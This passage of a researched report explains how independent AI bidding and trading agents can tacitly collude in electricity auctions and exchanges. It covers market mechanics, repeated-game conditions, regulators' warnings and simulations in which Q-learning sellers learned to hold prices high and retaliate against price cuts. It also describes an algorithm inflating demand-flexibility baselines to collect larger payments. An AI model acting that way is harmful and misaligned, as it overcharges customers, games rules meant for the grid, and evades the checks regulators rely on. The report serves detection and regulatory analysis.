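# Detecting coordination between independent AI agents in trading and electricity markets

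## What coordination means in these markets

Firms that trade on financial exchanges or sell into electricity markets increasingly let software choose prices and quantities. An *agent* here is a program that chooses a firm's bids, offers or orders with little or no human approval of each one. When several firms use agents in the same market, the programs interact repeatedly, and each firm's profit depends on what the others' programs do. Under some conditions, the programs can jointly keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between the people who run the firms, and sometimes without the programs communicating. Economists usually discuss this as algorithmic collusion. It is hard to detect mainly because ordinary causes, such as a shortage or one strong seller, can produce similar prices.

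### How an electricity auction sets the price

In many countries, a market operator runs an auction for wholesale electricity. Each plant owner offers a number of megawatts and the lowest price they will accept. The operator's software accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets demand. Every accepted plant then receives the same price, regardless of its owner's offer. ISO New England's *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026) explains that the marginal resource, the last and most expensive one the system needs, sets that price. Zhao, Botterud and Ilic (2023), in *Uniform Pricing vs Pay as Bid in 100%-Renewables Electricity Markets*, describe this "uniform pricing" as widely adopted, with one price per location or zone.

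Suppose four plants of 100 megawatts (MW) each can run in the next hour. The nuclear plant costs $10 per megawatt-hour to run, the coal plant $35, the gas plant $50 and the oil plant $80. All of them offer at cost, and demand is 250 MW. The operator takes all of the nuclear and coal output and half of the gas, and pays all three plants $50 per megawatt-hour. The nuclear plant earns $40 above its running cost on each megawatt-hour, the coal plant $15 and the gas plant nothing. Penn State's *Uniform Price Auction* notes that the marginal unit, the plant that sets the price, earns no profit when every supplier offers at its marginal cost. Its owner therefore has a reason to try a higher offer, but is held back by the risk of losing the sale to the plant with the next-higher offer.

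New England runs this auction in two markets. The day-ahead market sets a price for each hour of the following day, and the real-time market sets one every five minutes and settles differences from the day-ahead schedule. In an example from ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set*, a plant sells 100 MW a day ahead at $52, then another 50 MW in real time at $55, and collects $5,200 plus $2,750. The same firms therefore compete in 24 hourly auctions and 288 five-minute ones every day.

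The single price holds only while the lines can carry the power. Hedman (2025) shows this with two places connected by a line. A plant at the first place offers power at $50, a plant at the second offers it at $60, and all the customers are at the second. With 100 MW of demand and no limit on the line, the first plant serves everyone and the price is $50 in both places. If demand rises to 110 MW and the line is limited to 100 MW, the second plant has to supply the last 10 MW, and the price rises to $60 at the second place but stays at $50 at the first. Each of these is a *locational marginal price*, the cost of delivering one more megawatt to a particular point on the grid. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* splits such a price into a system-wide part, a part for energy lost in transmission and a part for congestion. New England has 900 pricing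 points.

Congestion also shrinks the market. Once the line is full, the $50 plant can't compete for the last 10 MW, and if the $60 plant is the only one on its side of the line, its owner can ask for much more than $60. *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies* (Savitski, 2023) derives these prices for a three-point network and then extends the model to show how congestion affects market power.

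### How an exchange's order book works

For most of the trading day, traders on a share or futures exchange can send orders at any time, without waiting for a scheduled auction. A limit order sets a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody on the other side will meet that price, the order waits in the *order book*. The exchange ranks waiting orders by price, and usually ranks orders at the same price by arrival time. A new order trades first with the best-ranked order on the other side, then with the next in rank.

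Suppose the lowest sell orders are for 300 shares at $10.02 and another 500 at $10.03, while the highest buy order is at $10.00. To get 400 shares immediately, a buyer pays $10.02 each for 300 and $10.03 each for 100. Each trade happens at the waiting order's price, whereas the electricity auction sets a common clearing price. The two-cent gap between the best bid and the best ask is the *spread*. Market makers are firms that keep both buy and sell orders waiting and earn most of their money from the spread.

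High prices in an order book mostly appear as wide spreads, the gaps between the best buying and selling prices. If competition would narrow the spread to one cent but several market makers' agents all leave it at four, their customers pay the difference on every trade. An agent can easily undercut the others by asking $10.01 when they ask more. Its quote goes to the front of the queue, and every other agent with a data feed sees it almost at once, though generally without the name of the firm behind it. Some of Europe's electricity also trades in order books in the hours before delivery.

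### How an agent picks a bid

Two kinds of software bidder matter most for what follows, and they arrive at a number quite differently.

A reinforcement-learning bidder learns by trial and error. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, trained bidders of this kind for a simulated neighbourhood electricity market. In every simulated hour the agent receives a list of numbers: the last clearing price and volume, the time of day, its own generation, demand and battery charge, and some indicators of the state of the grid. A neural network turns the list into an action, here a price between 20 and 600 and a quantity between 0 and 180 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The market clears, the agent receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better than average results become more likely. What the training maximises is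 the expected value of

R₀ + δR₁ + δ²R₂ + …

where R is the reward in each round and δ, the *discount factor*, is the weight on the next round's reward relative to this one's. The study started from a δ of 0.99. One common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also limits the pace of learning: it typically gives no credit for making an action more than about 20 per cent likelier in a single update, so one lucky trade cannot overturn the whole policy.

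The agent's inputs don't include its rivals' strategies, but those strategies affect the price it receives. If last hour's price is an input, the network can learn to bid high after a high price and low after a low one. Even this crude rule is enough to make a rival's price cut costly.

A program prompts a language-model bidder with the firm's instructions, the plant's costs, recent prices, the results of earlier rounds and perhaps notes the model wrote to itself. The program extracts a price and a quantity from the model's reply, checks them against the market's limits and submits them. The model's weights usually stay fixed between rounds, so any adaptation comes from the history in the prompt. The prompt also states the objective in words, and the same model may bid differently if told to "maximise long-run profit" rather than "win as many sales as you can".

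### Coordination, market power and herding

Agents *coordinate* when their choices depend on one another in a way that raises their joint profit above what they would earn by optimising independently. Coordination becomes *collusion* when it comes at the expense of customers or other traders. Collusion is explicit if it rests on an agreement and tacit otherwise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader notion, unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and separates explicit from tacit by whether the parties communicate. It adds that this distinction may fail for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours, and that it can be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm. Defining coordination by behaviour and profit lets us identify it without first deciding whether the agents communicated or intended it.

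If all four plants offer at cost, the price is $50, which is the *competitive benchmark*. If the gas plant's owner instead offers at $79, the plant still sells its 50 MW, because the oil plant costs $80, and the price for everybody rises to $79. The *markup*, the gap between the actual price and the benchmark as a share of the benchmark, is 58 per cent. The owner has made a *best response*, the choice that earns most given what the others do, without coordinating with anyone. This is *unilateral market power*, one firm's ability to raise the price profitably while its rivals compete.

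Suppose instead that the gas and oil plants both offer at $140 and split the remaining 50 MW. The gas plant earns 25 × $90 = $2,250 in the hour and the oil plant 25 × $60 = $1,500. Either could offer $139, take the whole 50 MW and earn more, $4,450 for gas or $2,950 for oil. Their restraint makes no sense in a single round, and it is the mark of coordination. A high price alone is not evidence of coordination, because if the oil plant cost $141 to run, the gas plant could reach $140 on its own. In both cases the nuclear and coal plants collect $140 without doing anything to raise it.

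American market operators already look for market power. Chatterjee (2024), of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes two approaches. The first checks whether an offer exceeds the plant's reference level by a set threshold, such as $100 per megawatt-hour or 300 per cent, and then whether it moves the clearing price by more than a set limit. The second checks whether the three largest suppliers able to relieve a constraint are jointly necessary to do so. Neither approach tests whether the suppliers' agents respond to one another. If the reference levels were running costs, both $140 offers would pass the first approach's threshold check at those example values, although the price has nearly tripled.

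*Herding* looks like coordination because the agents do move together. Suppose both owners buy the same fuel-price forecast, the forecast is too high, and both agents raise their offers on the same morning. If one owner cancelled the subscription, the other agent's offers would not change. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication.

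### Coordination that is useful

Nothing in the definition of coordination makes it harmful, and in a power grid some of it is welcome. If every battery in a district discharges at the same price spike, the network ends up with a surplus it did not want. The neighbourhood market of Salazar-Peña and colleagues was an attempt to get agents to avoid this without a central controller. Eight simulated agents, among them a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm, traded on a standard 34-node test network, each with its own battery. They sent one another no messages. All of them saw the same broadcast indicators of grid condition, and the reward had cooperation built into it:

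reward = own result × (1 + system health × own contribution) − penalties

with penalties for trading with the outside utility and for unmet demand.

Agents that learned and acted independently kept the grid steadiest. The standard deviation of the grid balance was 39.1 kWh, against 57.4 under one central controller and 93.5 in a hybrid, where agents trained with central help and then acted alone. The independent agents were steady partly because they relied on imports. Local trades covered 40 per cent of demand, against 60 per cent under central control. Their score for coordination, which the study defines as one minus the imbalance as a share of grid capacity, was 0.7, against 0.9 under central control. The abstract gives a higher figure, 91.7 per cent of the centralised benchmark, but this appears to be a comparison of rewards.

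The independent agents' mean price was 253.9 on the study's scale, against 110.7 under central control. The study's explanation is a risk premium, since agents with no guarantee of supply bid more aggressively to secure it. That may be right, but the study contains no test that would separate a risk premium from market power or tacit collusion. It also used a single random seed. It is decent evidence that agents can learn to steady a network from shared signals when their designers reward them for it, but it is little evidence about agents whose only reward is their owner's profit.

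### Four routes to collusion

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *AI and collusion* (March 2026) describes four ways algorithms can bring about collusion. It credits the scheme to the competition-law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

The oldest route to coordination is a human agreement that software carries out. In a 2016 CMA case, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The software added speed and reliability, but the collusion was between people, who tend to leave evidence in emails.

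In *hub-and-spoke* coordination, rivals coordinate through a shared supplier and may never communicate directly. Several firms send confidential data to the same algorithm provider, which uses the pooled data to recommend or set their prices. An electricity example would be one optimiser bidding for batteries owned by several competitors. Investigators can look for evidence in the firms' contracts with the provider and the data they send it.

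In the CMA's *predictable agent* scenario, firms can coordinate without a hub. A firm runs an algorithm that reacts predictably to market events, for instance by following a leader's price increases and responding to any price cut with its own. Rivals learn that undercutting it is pointless. Anyone with access to the code can see this pattern, even though each firm can truthfully say that it wrote its program alone.

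The last route is *autonomous learning*. The owner asks only for profit, and the agent learns that competing less aggressively is more profitable when rivals' agents do the same. Early concern focused on reinforcement learners. The CMA now adds language-model agents, which have gradually moved to prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, though the results depend on the wording of the prompt. The only evidence in such a case may be the bids, the training set-up and any text the model produced along the way.

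The routes can overlap, for example when a hub's shared optimiser is a learning agent. Their legal status also differs. The CMA calls the first route unambiguously illegal, while the UK prohibition applies to predictable agents only to the extent that the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.

### Why repetition sustains high prices

In a single auction, an agent that wants profit would take the $4,450. It has a reason to forgo the money only if there is a next auction, and a small model shows how much weight the agent must give to that auction.

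Two sellers meet in round after round. If both keep their price high, each earns 100 per round. If one undercuts, it earns 180 in that round. If both compete, each earns 40. Suppose each follows a simple rule: keep the price high until the other undercuts, then compete for ever. Going back to competition is the *punishment*. A seller that never undercuts can expect a stream worth

100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100 / (1 − δ)

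and a seller that undercuts now can expect

180 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 180 + 40δ / (1 − δ).

Undercutting does not pay if the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (180 − 100) / (180 − 40) = 80 / 140 ≈ 0.57.

The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from cheating. The bottom is the distance between the best round and the punishment rounds.

Firms that interact hourly easily meet this condition, since a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, spread over 8,760 hours, gives a discount factor of about 0.99999 per round. The punishment also need not last forever. Undercutting gains a firm 80 once and each punishment round costs it 60, so at that discount factor two rounds of competition outweigh the gain.

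A threat of punishment can deter undercutting even if the rival responds slowly. If the rival takes L rounds to react, the undercutter earns 180 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ to the power L ≥ 0.57. At the hourly factor above, and with permanent punishment, the rival could take almost six years to react. But a learning agent uses the δ its designers set in the training code, regardless of the firm's cost of capital. If that δ is 0.99 per hour, the limit drops to about 55 hours. An agent trained to value only the current round has a δ of zero, so the threat of later punishment cannot deter it.

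The result assumes that payoffs are the same in every round, that no new seller enters to take the business, and that nobody knows which round is the last. If sellers knew, each would undercut in the last round, and therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The threat of punishment must also be credible, which it is if competing is a *Nash equilibrium* of the single round, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. The condition shows only that a high price can last once sellers have reached it. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, and the condition does not determine which of the two a pair of learning agents will reach.

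This reasoning depends most on the assumption that the rival notices the undercutting and responds to it. In an order book, the rival can see a better quote at once. In an electricity auction where the operator keeps individual offers confidential for a time, the rival may see only a lower clearing price and fewer sales of its own, and a windy night would produce much the same result. An agent that cannot tell the two apart will either retaliate when no one has undercut it or let the undercutter go on earning 180.

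## Why trading and electricity markets are prone to coordination

The risk of coordination is very high in wholesale electricity and financial trading because these markets combine several conditions that make coordination easy to learn and hard to break up. This judgement is based on how the markets work and does not show how often agents actually coordinate in them. Electricity markets have nearly all of the conditions. Exchanges have those related to speed and visibility, often in a stronger form, but mostly lack those created by power lines and captive customers.

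Australian officials have examined the conditions for coordination in the most detail. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the rules for the National Electricity Market (NEM), which supplies most Australians. Its staff wrote *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* in July 2024, but the commission did not publish it until September 2025 (McArdle, 2025, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*). The staff concluded that the NEM is susceptible to collusion and that the risk has grown, partly because firms can see more of what their rivals are doing and partly because AI makes collusion easier to sustain.

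### Sellers, customers and power lines

A high price is easier to hold among few sellers, because each keeps a larger share of the joint profit and has less to gain by taking the rest. In the simplest textbook case, n identical sellers split a profit of 1 in every round. An undercutter takes the whole of it once, after which everyone competes and earns nothing. Holding the price is worth (1/n) / (1 − δ), and this is at least 1 when

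δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. For agents with a δ of 0.99, the formula alone would allow collusion among a hundred sellers. In practice, collusion is harder to reach with many sellers, because all of their programs must stop undercutting at roughly the same time.

AEMC staff calculated that the ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80 per cent of the NEM's electricity in 2023. New rivals enter slowly because a plant is expensive to build, usually needs land near a transmission line, and can take more than three years to plan and build. Electricity is also the same whichever company generates it, so companies compete almost entirely on price. On exchanges, anyone with a broker can buy or sell, so trading is concentrated in this way only for particular products in which a handful of market makers supply most of the quotes.

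Power auctions also let several owners raise the price together without any of them risking much. An owner in the NEM spreads its output over ten price bands. It sets the bands' prices the day before, but can move output between bands until just before the operator runs the auction. AEMC staff were particularly concerned about a group of owners each moving a little output from low bands to high ones.

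The nuclear, coal, gas and oil plants from the earlier example have 100 MW each and running costs of $10, $35, $50 and $80. If demand is 275 MW and every plant offers all of its output at cost, the gas plant sets the price at $50. If the nuclear, coal and gas plants each move 10 MW to a price band above $80, only 270 MW remain on offer at $50 or less, so the oil plant has to supply the last 5 MW and the price rises to $80.

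| Plant | Hourly profit if all offer in full | If all three hold back 10 MW | If it holds back but one of the others does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $4,000 | $6,300 | $3,600 |
| Coal | $1,500 | $4,050 | $1,350 |
| Gas | $0 | $2,700 | $0 |

By holding back, the nuclear plant risks $400 to gain $2,300, and the gas plant risks nothing. Nor would a plant profit from returning its capacity to the market while the other two hold back. If the nuclear plant returned its 10 MW, for example, the price would drop to $50 and its profit to $4,000. But the same $80 price can arise without coordination, because the nuclear plant could hold back 26 MW on its own and earn $5,180.

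Coordination is more profitable when customers cannot react to the wholesale price. The NEM is largely a one-sided market, in which generators bid and most consumers use what they need regardless of that price. In the earlier example of an hour with 250 MW of demand, the gas and oil plants both offered at $140 and split the last 50 MW, and the gas plant earned $2,250. Suppose customers instead used half a megawatt less for every dollar above $50. Demand at $140 would be 205 MW, the two plants would have only 5 MW to share, and the gas plant would earn $225. It could earn about $1,030 by acting alone and offering at $79, just below the oil plant. No price at which the two split the sales equally would earn it more. This is mostly not a problem on exchanges, because an investor who finds the spread too wide can often wait, though a fund that has to trade before the close cannot.

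Unlike trading markets, electricity markets have transmission congestion. A full line can reduce a market of ten companies to two for an hour, and AEMC staff note that this creates intermittent periods of regional market power. Coordination is easiest between two sellers, and the same two agents will face each other repeatedly because the same lines tend to fill under the same conditions.

### Repetition and what rivals can see

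In 2021 the NEM moved from settling trades every 30 minutes to settling them every five. According to AEMC staff, this raised the number of times competitors meet each day from 48 to 288. More frequent rounds shorten the time in which an undercutter can profit before its rivals respond, which makes the repeated-game condition easier to satisfy. They also give a learning agent more practice, with 105,120 rounds a year instead of 17,520. Agents can interact even more often on exchanges, where trading is continuous and an agent can respond to a rival's quote within a fraction of a second.

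Repeated auctions help agents coordinate only if they can tell whether a price fell because a rival undercut them or because wind output was high, and published data can remove that doubt. The Australian operator updates its forecast of the coming auctions every five minutes and publishes it with data on every network constraint. Some participants, and now some software companies, have learned to interpret these files. According to the AEMC staff, this lets a firm almost see its competitors' output targets for the rest of the trading day, watch how each of its own rebids changes those targets, and work out whether its plant is setting the price. The operator also sells firms access to an offline copy of the program that runs the auction, which could help them test pricing strategies.

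The best real-world evidence on published data in the AEMC paper comes from petrol stations in Perth, where retailers could see the next day's price at every station. The economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that BP led a series of price increases, that its rivals learned to follow, and that tacit collusion raised profit margins by up to 57 per cent between 2010 and 2015. The case shows that a rule meant to help customers compare prices can help sellers more than customers, though the AEMC staff cite it as an example of tacit collusion in general and don't attribute it to algorithms.

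An agent can see undercutting in an order book and respond immediately, but it may not be able to target the firm responsible because orders are generally anonymous.

### Shared software and speed

Competing firms often buy their software from the same providers. In 2021, fifteen technology providers supplied systems that could automatically decide on bids and submit them to Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM). Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) single out Mosaic, from the battery company Fluence. Mosaic forecasts prices from thousands of variables, calculates the best bids for each period up to the following day, and writes the files the market operator requires.

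A shared supplier can cause two different problems. If Mosaic or a similar product gave two rivals the same price forecast and optimised each one's profit separately, their bids would move together, which is herding. If it used one client's confidential plans when bidding for the other, or maximised their joint profit, it would be the hub in hub-and-spoke coordination. The bids alone might look the same in both cases. Nothing in the AEMC paper suggests that any provider misuses confidential plans or maximises clients' joint profit, and it is hard to judge concentration from a count of 15 providers without knowing each one's market share.

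Financial firms face the same exposure when they use common models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit at the same time. Such herding would be dangerous even if no agent responded to another.

Software also acts faster and more often than people can check. Participants in the NEM submitted well over a million bids in October 2021, an average of at least 22 a minute, and McArdle reports that the volume has kept growing. The rules require suitable staff to be available at all times, but AEMC staff had heard anecdotally that some companies leave a single trader on duty overnight, or nobody if an auto-bidder is running. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference of central bankers that firms probably could not have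 a person check everything their agents do, as CNA reported in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

Pricing programs can drive each other's prices up when nobody is watching, as happened with a biology textbook on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 1.27 times the average of its competitors' prices, while another's charged 0.9983 times the lowest. Each full round of repricing between the two multiplied the price by about 1.268, and the book eventually reached $23 million. From a starting price of $100, that would take about 52 rounds, or less than four and a half hours in a five-minute market. This is better described as a malfunction, since a seller makes no profit from a price that nobody will pay, although the AEMC staff class it as algorithmic collusion.

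### A scenario from the power grid

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, put several of these conditions together in a story about a future grid. The firms in it include operators of *virtual power plants*, which pool many small batteries, solar panels and other devices and sell their output as if it came from one plant. Prices rise in four steps:

1. Each firm programs its algorithm to maximise profit, with competitors' actions as an important input.
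2. Firm A's algorithm raises its offer a little.
3. Firm B's algorithm notices the change and raises its own offer, having recognised that it can keep its share of sales and earn more on each one.
4. Firm A's algorithm observes that B has followed, and either keeps the higher price or raises it again.

Darius and colleagues constructed this hypothetical scenario from earlier research to identify possible risks. They did not run the agents or examine a market's bids. The scenario depends mainly on the third step. When A raises its offer, B could leave its own unchanged and take some of A's sales, which would usually earn it more in a single round. B has a reason to follow only if it expects A to react to what it does, and the four steps include no punishment from which B could learn to expect this. The scenario also assumes that B can observe A's offer, which is true in only some electricity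 markets.

Darius and colleagues compare the process to hub-and-spoke coordination, with a software vendor as the hub. But a hub makes the four steps largely unnecessary, because a vendor that bids for both firms can raise both offers without either algorithm monitoring the other. Darius and colleagues also suggest that herding and collusion could reinforce each other. For example, trading bots that use the same optimistic forecast all buy, momentum traders follow, the trade press reports the rise, and colluding algorithms push the price up further. An investigator would then find both a common cause and coordination in the same hours of data.

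### Warnings from officials

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole, has discussed trading agents several times. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) asked whether AI models could harm financial stability. He focused on "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous strategies that the traders in charge only partly understand. Kitco (2024) reported his warning that such agents might collude illegally in ways that would be hard for people to detect. He wanted firms to test the agents extensively against one another before using them, and stressed that these were his personal views.

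In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning doesn't contradict his earlier statement, which was only about risk at the time. Agents have to respond to one another to collude, but they can amplify volatility or all stop quoting at once just by reacting in the same way to the same news.

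The full committee put more emphasis on that second kind of danger. In its November 2026 assessment, summarised in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), it considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information, and judged that firms still make only limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions. Of the firms that fully answered a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they are weak evidence about trading desks. Breeden thought in June that trading firms mostly give autonomous AI lower-risk operational tasks, though she expected that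 this could change quickly.

For British electricity, the main official document is *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2026), an independent review for the UK government published in September. Lucy Yu is the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, and most of her recommendations concern how to use more AI on the grid safely. She also warns of tacit collusion, according to 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg's coverage. She says separate AI agents might adopt the same anti-competitive behaviour without exchanging messages, negotiating or intending to collude, and regulators would struggle both to notice it and to fit it under existing competition law. She wants regulators to start monitoring before it happens.

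Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) draws on about 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews. These are a good way to find out where companies use AI, but they are unlikely to reveal collusion that none of the companies intended, so the warning is best read as a forecast.

### Manipulation that needs no partner

Yu's clearest example of abuse involves no coordination. Britain's system operator runs a Demand Flexibility Service that pays households to use less electricity when supplies are tight. It cannot measure what a household would otherwise have used, so it estimates a *baseline* from past consumption and pays the household for using less than that. In the case 凤凰网 relays, the operator usually calls on households at 7 pm. An algorithm learns this and makes a heat pump or home battery use extra power at that hour on earlier days, which raises the baseline and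 makes the later reduction look larger.

*All about that baseline* (Grimwood, 2026) describes a common method that sets the baseline at the site's average use in the same period over the last ten eligible weekdays, leaving out days when someone called for a reduction. Suppose the operator pays £1 for each kWh saved. A home that normally uses 1 kWh between 7 and 8 pm earns 50p if it cuts its use to 0.5 kWh when asked. If its agent charges the battery with 2 kWh at 7 pm, instead of overnight, on each of the ten weekdays before, the baseline rises to 3 kWh, and using the same 0.5 kWh on the day earns £2.50.

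If power at 7 pm costs 10p per kWh more than overnight power, the ten days of charging cost an extra £2, and a single event earns back only that amount. But event days are excluded from the average, so a second event the next day earns another £2 with no further charging. The ten days of charging also add to demand at the hour when the grid is most likely to be short of power.

People have already gamed these baselines without AI. The first version of the service adjusted each baseline for consumption earlier on the same day, so households could raise their baselines by wasting electricity for a few hours instead of ten days. Grimwood reports that some households earned tens of pounds per event this way, if not hundreds, and explained the method to others on internet forums. The operator then removed the adjustment. According to the Chinese report, Yu is concerned that AI can do the same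 thing quickly, continuously and on a large scale. The report identifies no agent that has done so.

Companies that pool household devices and sell the savings in the wholesale market have more freedom in setting baselines, because they can design their own and submit them without prior approval. An industry source gave Grimwood an analysis in which one company's baselines for two weeks in July were about three times its metered consumption. The company replied that some of its sites have their own generation and storage, which reduces what they draw from the grid. Outsiders cannot verify either account because the underlying customer data are not public. Elizabeth Allkins, a consultant who used to work for the supplier Ovo, pointed out to Grimwood that a company with a willing trading partner can also get the baseline it wants by triggering trivial events on chosen days, because those days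 are then excluded from the average.

In these cases, no participant's gain depends on what the others do. If a single optimiser ran ten thousand home batteries and inflated every baseline at 7 pm, market data would show ten thousand devices moving together. A test that looked only for similar behaviour would flag them, but an investigator who concluded that the homes were colluding would have misidentified the offence, which was baseline inflation by one optimiser.

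### What works against coordination

Generators sell much of their output in advance, which weakens their incentive to push up the auction price. Under a *swap* contract, the generator and its customer settle the difference between the auction price and an agreed price, so the generator ends up with the agreed price. If the nuclear plant in the earlier example had sold 90 MW by swap at $50, holding back its other 10 MW would leave it with $3,600 instead of $4,000, even if that raised the auction price to $80. The AEMC staff think contracts dampen the risk on balance, but less so over time. Contracts expire, and if auction prices have been high for a year, the new contracts will be more expensive too, so a patient seller can still gain from pushing up the auction price.

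They also count the NEM's price cap as a restraint, because it limits what colluding sellers can earn. But a study they cite elsewhere, by Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango, found that American credit card companies tended to move their prices towards ceilings above the market level, apparently because the ceiling gave them an obvious number to aim for. A price cap could also give bidding agents a number to aim for.

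New entrants can undercut high prices, and batteries are the most important of them. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* describes the hope that home batteries will make collusion unprofitable by discharging whenever prices rise above normal. Large batteries are less certain to help, because established generators own or control many of them. Tesla, which has a commercial interest in batteries, however, told an Australian consultation that independent producers are making ownership more diverse, and that gas plants share the bidding traits that worry regulators about batteries. Home batteries would also be much less useful against collusion if a few companies' optimisers controlled most of them.

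In the June quarter of 2025, the price averaged A$478 per megawatt-hour when discharging batteries set it, nearly twice the figure of a year earlier and nearly three times the average when gas plants set it. RenewEconomy presents this as market power. It may be, but we would expect a high average even under competition, because battery operators save their charge for expensive hours, and selling energy now means giving up the chance to sell it later.

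Differences in cost also make it harder for agents to settle on a price without communicating. If demand responds to price at all, a plant that is expensive to run profits most at a higher common price than one that is cheap to run. A battery's cost is mostly the value of the sale it could make later. That value changes from hour to hour, and rivals can only guess it.

Noise also makes coordination less profitable and harder to learn. Take two sellers that each earn 100 per round at the high price and 40 when they compete. Suppose that in one of every 20 rounds at the high price, the weather makes it look as if one seller has undercut the other, and each false alarm sets off ten rounds of competition. The sellers will spend a third of their time competing, and their average profit will fall from 100 to 80. Coordinating is still more profitable than competing at that rate, but a learning agent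 has a much weaker signal to learn from. Noise matters less where the operator publishes enough data for rivals to distinguish the effects of weather from undercutting.

No proven case of autonomous collusion in a power market has come to light. RenewEconomy noted in 2025 that there was no overt evidence of AI systems colluding over battery trading, and the AEMC staff had to look to other industries for evidence from real markets. The closest they found was a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which average margins rose by 9 per cent after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and by 29 per cent where only two stations shared a postcode. Petrol, like electricity, is an identical product with few local sellers and prices that rivals can see. The lack of a case from electricity is only mildly reassuring, because the AEMC staff also found few methods that could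 have detected one.

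## What learning agents have done in simulated markets

Nearly all the detailed evidence on how bidding and trading agents come to coordinate is from simulations. One reason, given by Goldstein (2026) in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, is that market data do not show which traders use which algorithms. In a simulation, researchers write the agents and set the costs, so they can calculate the competitive outcome exactly and rerun the market with one agent's behaviour changed. The results show what a detector would have to find, but not how often such coordination occurs in real markets.

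### Two sellers that learned to retaliate

Most later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had two programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each program used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds its estimate of the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. After every round, it updates the cell it has just used:

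new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 5.00. The seller earns 0.30, and the best cell in the next row holds 5.20. The new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest value in the current row, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. It explores less as training goes on.

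The programs could choose among 15 prices, and the only thing they remembered was the pair of prices from the previous round. That gives 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each unit cost 1 to make, and seller 1's sales were

exp(8 − 4p₁) / (1 + exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each seller charges about 1.47 and earns 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues placed the programs' profits between these two levels with a *profit index*:

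Δ = (observed profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Trained programs scored between about 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In a typical set-up, the index fell from about 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs were coordinating by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single round. High profits alone would not have shown coordination, because two bad learners might get stuck at high prices by accident. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back to the old level over several more rounds. The retaliation usually made the original cut unprofitable. Nobody had programmed it, and the programs could communicate only through their prices.

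### A simulated exchange

An agent on an exchange often faces a harder problem, because it sees the price but cannot tell whose orders moved it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learners could still coordinate there. In each round of their simulation, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and then find out what it was worth. There are four kinds of participant:

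- Informed speculators know the asset's value before they trade. These are the learning agents.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors, such as retail traders who follow charts, sell when the price is above the asset's average value and buy when it is below, whatever the news.
- A market maker sees the speculators' and noise traders' orders only as a single total, and sets the price.

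A speculator that buys on good news pushes the price towards the true value and so reduces its own profit. In the main experiments, the insensitive investors sell 500 units for every $1 (to give the model a currency) by which the price exceeds the average value. Each unit a speculator buys therefore raises the price by about 0.2 cents. Suppose two speculators learn that the asset is worth $1 more than average. Using the study's formulas, we can work out what each should order:

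| | Order | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 each | 67 cents | $55.56 each |
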